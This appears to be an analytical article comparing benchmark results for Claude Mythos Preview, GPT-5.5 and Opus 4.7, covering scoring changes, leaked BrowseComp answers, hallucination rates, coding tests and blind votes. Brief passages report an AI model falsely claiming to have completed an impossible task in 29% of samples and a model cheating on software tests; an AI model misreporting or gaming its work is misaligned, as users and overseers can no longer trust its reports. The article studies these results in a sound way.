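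The other change gives a correct empty answer full marks instead of zero. To explain Mythos Preview's lead by itself, this change would require an empty list to be the correct answer to at least 12% of the questions on the shorter texts and 29% of those on the longer texts. The two changes together could explain much of the lead on the shorter texts. The lead on the longer texts is more likely to be real, but outsiders can't rerun those questions through Anthropic's public interface because they exceed its limit of a million tokens.

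### BrowseComp and leaked answers

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find hard-to-find facts on the open web. Some of its answers have leaked online, and Anthropic thinks they probably ended up in Mythos Preview's training data. To estimate how many, Anthropic ran the model with no tools and no thinking, so it could not look anything up. It still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly.

Not all of that is memorization, because in some long transcripts the model worked through the possibilities and deduced the answer from what it knew. When Anthropic counted only transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens, which leave less room for deduction, 15.1% of the answers were correct. Anthropic considers this figure the better upper limit on memorization.

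Subtracting the 15.1% from 86.9% would overstate the effect of memorization, because Mythos Preview could have found many of the memorized answers by searching. If it had memorized 15.1% of the answers and got all of those questions right, it would have answered 84.6% of the remaining questions correctly (71.8 of 84.9 percentage points). If the memorized questions were otherwise of average difficulty, memorization raised the score by at most 2.3 points, which is nearly the whole lead over standard GPT-5.5's 84.4%. But OpenAI's announcement reports no memorization check for GPT-5.5, which may have learned the same answers.

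GPT-5.5 Pro's lead could partly reflect how much compute each model used, because scores on this test rise as a model uses more tokens to search. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 84.3% on its own and 88.5% when several copies worked together. In June, Anthropic listed a slightly higher score for Mythos Preview, 87.9%, which reduces GPT-5.5 Pro's lead to 2.2 points, or 1.8 standard errors.

### Other readings of the same scores

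The article *Claude Mythos Vs. GPT-5.5*, on the website Yellow, repeats the count of six out of nine but describes Terminal-Bench as the one test GPT-5.5 "clearly wins". GPT-5.5's lead there is less than one task, which is too small to be a clear win, and the two models probably ran in different harnesses. Anthropic used Terminus-2 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% when Vals AI ran it in Terminus-2, which would put Mythos Preview 8.8 points ahead. That isn't conclusive either, because the gap is only 1.4 standard errors and GPT-5.5 was unusually slow in that run. Anthropic also reported 92.1% for Mythos Preview on a repaired version of the benchmark with four-hour limits, but there is no GPT-5.5 score to compare it with.

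*How good is Mythos?* estimates how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the general trend. For each test, it plots the best scores of earlier models by date and extends the trend to estimate when it would have reached Mythos Preview's score. For Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the estimate is about 1.2 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, or around the middle of May.

| Test | Mythos Preview's lead over the trend |
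|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 3 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 1.6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 1.2 months |
| OSWorld | About on trend |
| Cyber tests combined | 0.75 months (GPT-5.5: 1.36 months) |

Mythos Preview's 15-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam can amount to so little time on the trend because GPT-5.5 was not close to the best score. The record before Mythos Preview was 46.4%, five points above GPT-5.5's score. The R&D World table compares Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, while the trend also includes models that scored higher than GPT-5.5.

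The author also estimated Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. With Epoch AI's usual tests, the estimate put the model one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Adding SWE-Bench Pro and a few other tests, and dropping SWE-bench Verified, raised the estimate to two months. Anthropic's version of the index suggests a lead of five to seven months, but its trend line includes only Anthropic's models.

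Even a lead of one or two months depends on how the models are dated. The analysis dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their public release. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. By that measure, the public waited about two months for a Claude model of Mythos Preview's strength, which is as long as the estimated lead.

The analysis found the two models level on cybersecurity, based on CyberGym, early government tests and a Microsoft benchmark. Epoch AI noted in June that skeptics of Anthropic's claims had made the same point about a range of cyber tests.

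### Tests of both models under one set-up

AISI ran both models on the same cyber tests. Based on the results, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. No published test of both models under the same set-up is known for other kinds of work. A likely reason is that Anthropic's terms limited the partner organizations to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity.

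Later tables resemble such tests, but they take most or all of their GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI. In June, a follow-up by R&D World (2026) listed the corrected Mythos Preview scores beside GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI's launch materials. The main table in Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card directly lists scores for both models on the same test in ten rows, and Mythos Preview leads in nine of them. Most of the GPT-5.5 scores in that table are also OpenAI's own. On two medical tests, for example, a Claude model graded Mythos Preview, while OpenAI used its own grader for GPT-5.5.

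The exception among the ten is ArxivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% and Mythos Preview 68.7%. Anthropic ran the Claude models and took GPT-5.5's score from the test's public leaderboard. There were 71 problems, so the difference is about two problems and could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic ran its own test of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using mini-SWE-agent, the harness it had adopted for its newer models, and got 83%. But it published no score for Mythos Preview in that harness, so this wasn't a matched comparison of the two models.

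The nonprofit METR gives the models it measures a common set of tasks, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes such tasks about half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements in this range unstable. The tasks could therefore show a clear gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview only if GPT-5.5's horizon were well below 16 hours.

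## Outside tests of the two public models

Anyone with API access could test GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so more tests cover both of these models than cover both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 in most of these tests, though not always by as much as OpenAI's table suggests. But people who voted on unlabeled answers tended to prefer Claude.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

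On launch day, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on its Intelligence Index in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 60 at xhigh effort on version 4.0 of the index, according to the article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. Opus 4.7 at max effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57.

The index combines ten tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Its launch-day report shows which of the two models did better on several of them, but doesn't give both models' scores on every test.

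| Test | What it measures | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office and professional work | GPT-5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult command-line tasks | GPT-5.5 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | GPT-5.5 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | GPT-5.5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | Opus 4.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service | Not stated |
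| SciCode | Scientific programming | Not stated |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | Not stated |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Not stated |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Not stated |

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on three more tests, where it came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also led on APEX-Agents-AA, an agent test that Artificial Analysis had just added to its site but that isn't part of the index.

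According to The Decoder, the ten tests fall into four categories (agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general), each worth a quarter of the score. A model could therefore lead by three points by scoring three points higher in every category, or by scoring 12 points higher in one and the same in the others. Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. The best models scored 73 on the version before 4.0 and 50 on version 4.0 when it came out.

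Artificial Analysis gave no margin of error for GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7, but the lead is three points, the same as the difference between GPT-5.5's own medium and xhigh reasoning settings. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a copy of the version 4.0 ranking from 31 May, lists GPT-5.5 at 57 on medium effort, 59 on high and 60 on xhigh. By then, Opus 4.8 was ahead of both models with 61.

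OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to GPT-5.5 at all five effort levels before the release. This let the firm publish on launch day, and OpenAI cited its indexes in the launch announcement. A testing firm that wants early access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though early access doesn't change a model's answers. Artificial Analysis also published an unflattering result, on how often GPT-5.5 guesses. Vals AI published its GPT-5.5 results on launch day too, 23 April, a day before the API opened, so it probably also had early access.

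### What each model cost to run

Artificial Analysis also reports how much it cost to run each model on the whole index.

| Model and effort | Index score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | $3,400 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | $1,200 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 57 | $4,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | $900 |

The $3,400 figure is calculated from the firm's statement that GPT-5.5 at xhigh was 30% cheaper than Opus 4.7 at max. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 matched Opus 4.7's score for a quarter of the cost. At low effort, it did about as well as Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned off, and cost about $500 compared with $1,000 for Opus 4.7.

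Opus 4.7 costs less per output token than GPT-5.5, so its higher total cost comes from using more tokens. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 produced 75 million tokens at xhigh, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4. OpenAI doubled the price per token from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the lower token use limited the increase in the cost of running the index to about 20%.

The comparison at equal scores may overstate GPT-5.5's cost advantage, because it sets GPT-5.5 at a middle setting against Opus 4.7 at its most expensive one. The last step up in effort often raises cost much more than skill. Going from 57 to 60 almost tripled GPT-5.5's cost. If Opus 4.7 scored nearly 57 at a lower setting, a customer could have had most of its ability for less than $4,800. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also scored 57, for less than either model.

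### Knowledge and guessing

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer a question or abstain. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. Its "hallucination rate" was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The 86% does not mean that 86% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

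hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Opus 4.7 scored 26 and GPT-5.5 scored 20. Combining these scores with the hallucination rates gives rough counts of correct, wrong and declined answers per 100 questions.

| Out of 100 questions | GPT-5.5, xhigh | Opus 4.7, max |
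|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 46 |
| Wrong | 37 | 20 |
| Declined or partly right | 6 | 35 |

(The second column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, but it almost never declined to answer. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 61% of GPT-5.5's and about 70% of Opus 4.7's were right.

GPT-5.5 gives 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 4.7, but also 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true for someone brainstorming, who can check each suggestion, but it is unlikely for someone looking up a drug dose.

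None of the 20 rows in OpenAI's launch table with scores for both models measures this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar fault in GPT-5.5's programming work. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The article gives no figure for Opus 4.7.

### Coding tests

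OpenAI's most prominent loss was on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.7 led, but GPT-5.5 did better on most outside coding tests. It led on Terminal-Bench Hard, on the full Terminal-Bench when Vals AI ran both models in the same harness, and by 16 points on DeepSWE.

To avoid contamination, SWE-rebench's developers regularly collect new tasks from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, and mark any result that includes tasks older than the model. Each model attempts every task five times, and the leaderboard shows the average.

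A copy of the SWE-rebench leaderboard from just after Opus 4.7's release has no score for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, but it shows how precise the test is. Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% on the 57 tasks, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 62.8%. The leaderboard's error ranges, 0.7 points for Opus 4.6 and 1.8 for GPT-5.4, are too narrow to include the uncertainty from the developers' selection of tasks. With 57 tasks, that uncertainty alone gives each score a standard error of more than six points.

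Results for GPT-5.5 come second-hand from TheWinCentral. GPT-5.5 solved 58.9% of the tasks at medium effort, at an average of $0.98 per task, and 62.7% at xhigh, at $2.25. At medium effort it solved more tasks than Opus 4.8 did at high effort, and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same as Opus 4.7 at high. That places GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7, but TheWinCentral gives no score for either Claude model. If the later set of tasks was about as small as the earlier one, a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance. The scores also can't be compared with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 above, because the tasks change over time.

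*The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was the first model to solve a task in ProgramBench, which lets the model choose its programming language. GPT-5.5 solved the task at both high and xhigh effort, once in C and once in Python. Lieret adds that GPT-5.5 was significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every metric when both models ran at xhigh. The post gives no scores. Almost all of the tasks were still unsolved, so the comparison must be based mainly on partial results.

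Each of these coding results is weak evidence alone, but they come from different authors and different tasks, and all favor GPT-5.5. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro reflects a general advantage in coding. It could still reflect an advantage on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions spell out most of the work.

### Epoch AI and METR

In May, the two models scored close together on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports 158 for GPT-5.5 and approximately 156 for Opus 4.7, with Gemini 3.1 Pro between them at 157. It gives an error range only for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159 with a 90% range of about 155 to 161. If the other ranges are similarly wide, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to show which is more capable. The order is the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but the two indexes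 aren't fully independent, because indexes of this kind tend to include the same well-known tests.

For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI uses a shared harness that includes editing tools in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's styles. It limits tokens per task rather than time, and models rarely reach the limit. But Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", which limits what even a well-run comparison could show.

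METR has published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and its page, last updated in May, lists both among recent models it hasn't measured. The lack of a measurement isn't evidence about the models' abilities. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. One evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because METR runs each task six times and has people review any run in which the model may have cheated.

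### Blind votes

The website Arena ranks models using ratings based on users' votes. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. GPT-5.5 at high effort ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development on 27 April, four days after its release. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that Claude Opus models held the top places for text, images, documents, search and code, and that GPT-5.5 was outside the top five in most rankings.

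The votes measure which answer people prefer when they don't know which model produced it. This removes brand bias, but voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer has to judge the reply by how clear and plausible it is. Tone, length and layout therefore strongly affect the votes, unlike scores on a test with a fixed answer. In web development, a voter can see whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but is unlikely to notice a security flaw.

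Terminal-Bench tasks also have precise requirements, while a person chatting with a model may type one vague sentence. A model that is good at guessing what people want will do better with voters than on a test with precise requirements.

GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on GDPval. If people did the grading, as in earlier rounds, then human judges don't always favor Claude. But GDPval's graders have much more time and information than Arena's voters, and they judge finished documents rather than conversations.

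Ranks can make small differences look large. By the formula given earlier for GDPval-AA, a model rated 30 points above another should win only 54% of the votes between them, and several models may fit within those 30 points. One company can also take several places with different versions of its model. GPT-5.5 could therefore have placed seventh while losing to the leaders only slightly more often than it beat them. The lower effort setting probably doesn't explain its position, because high and xhigh were only a point apart on the Artificial Analysis index.

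### Early users

Engineers at SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kan and colleagues work, used GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release. Nearly all of them had previously used only Claude for coding, but afterward most switched between the two depending on the task.

One engineer liked that GPT-5.5 in Codex read much of the existing code before changing anything, while Opus 4.7 often took a quick look and started editing. Another used Codex to review code and look for bugs. Others complained that Codex took instructions too literally and was worse than Claude Code at working out what they meant. One found it too cautious about changing code, and learned to double-check its work whenever it described a change as a "narrow fix".

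Kan and colleagues also asked both companies' models to build a new dashboard for a spreadsheet model, and gave them an existing dashboard as an example. The Claude model copied the example's homepage, which the engineers wanted but hadn't asked for, while GPT-5.5 left the homepage out. But GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate. Claude made up many of its numbers and put Nvidia chips in charts about Google's chips. Some of the engineers now start new projects in Claude and switch to Codex for hard problems and bugs.

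These reports fit the other evidence surprisingly well, since a model that is strong on precisely defined problems and weak at guessing intentions should do well on tests and less well in blind votes. But they are very weak evidence. The dashboard trial was a single task, and it used Claude Opus 4.6 rather than 4.7. OpenAI had chosen the firm as an early tester, and the engineers knew which model they were using.

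They were also comparing whole products. On 23 April Anthropic disclosed three bugs that affected nearly all users of Claude Code in March and April. The last was present from 16 to 20 April, the first five days Opus 4.7 was available. Some early complaints about Opus 4.7 may therefore have been about Claude Code rather than the model.

### OpenAI's headline results

The outside tests cover some of GPT-5.5's seven leads in OpenAI's summary table much better than others.

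| Headline result | OpenAI's lead (points) | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.3 | Supports the lead, though it is usually smaller in a shared harness |
| GDPval | 4.6 | Same order on GDPval-AA, but nearly tied |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 | 7.9 and 12.5 | Indirect support on Tier 4, from an older OpenAI model |
| CyberGym | 8.7 | No comparison with Opus 4.7 |
| BrowseComp | 5.1 | No comparison with Opus 4.7 |
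| OSWorld-Verified | 0.7 | No comparison with Opus 4.7 |

Outside support for OpenAI's results is strongest on Terminal-Bench, where three testers ran both models and all found GPT-5.5 ahead. The only evidence for its CyberGym lead is still the two companies' own runs.

The outside tests don't contradict any headline row, but they do contradict the summary table's overall impression that GPT-5.5 was better than Opus 4.7 at everything. Opus 4.7 was much more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer, and voters on Arena preferred Claude models for most kinds of request. Opus 4.7's win on SWE-Bench Pro, which isn't in the summary table, is the row that fits the outside tests worst.
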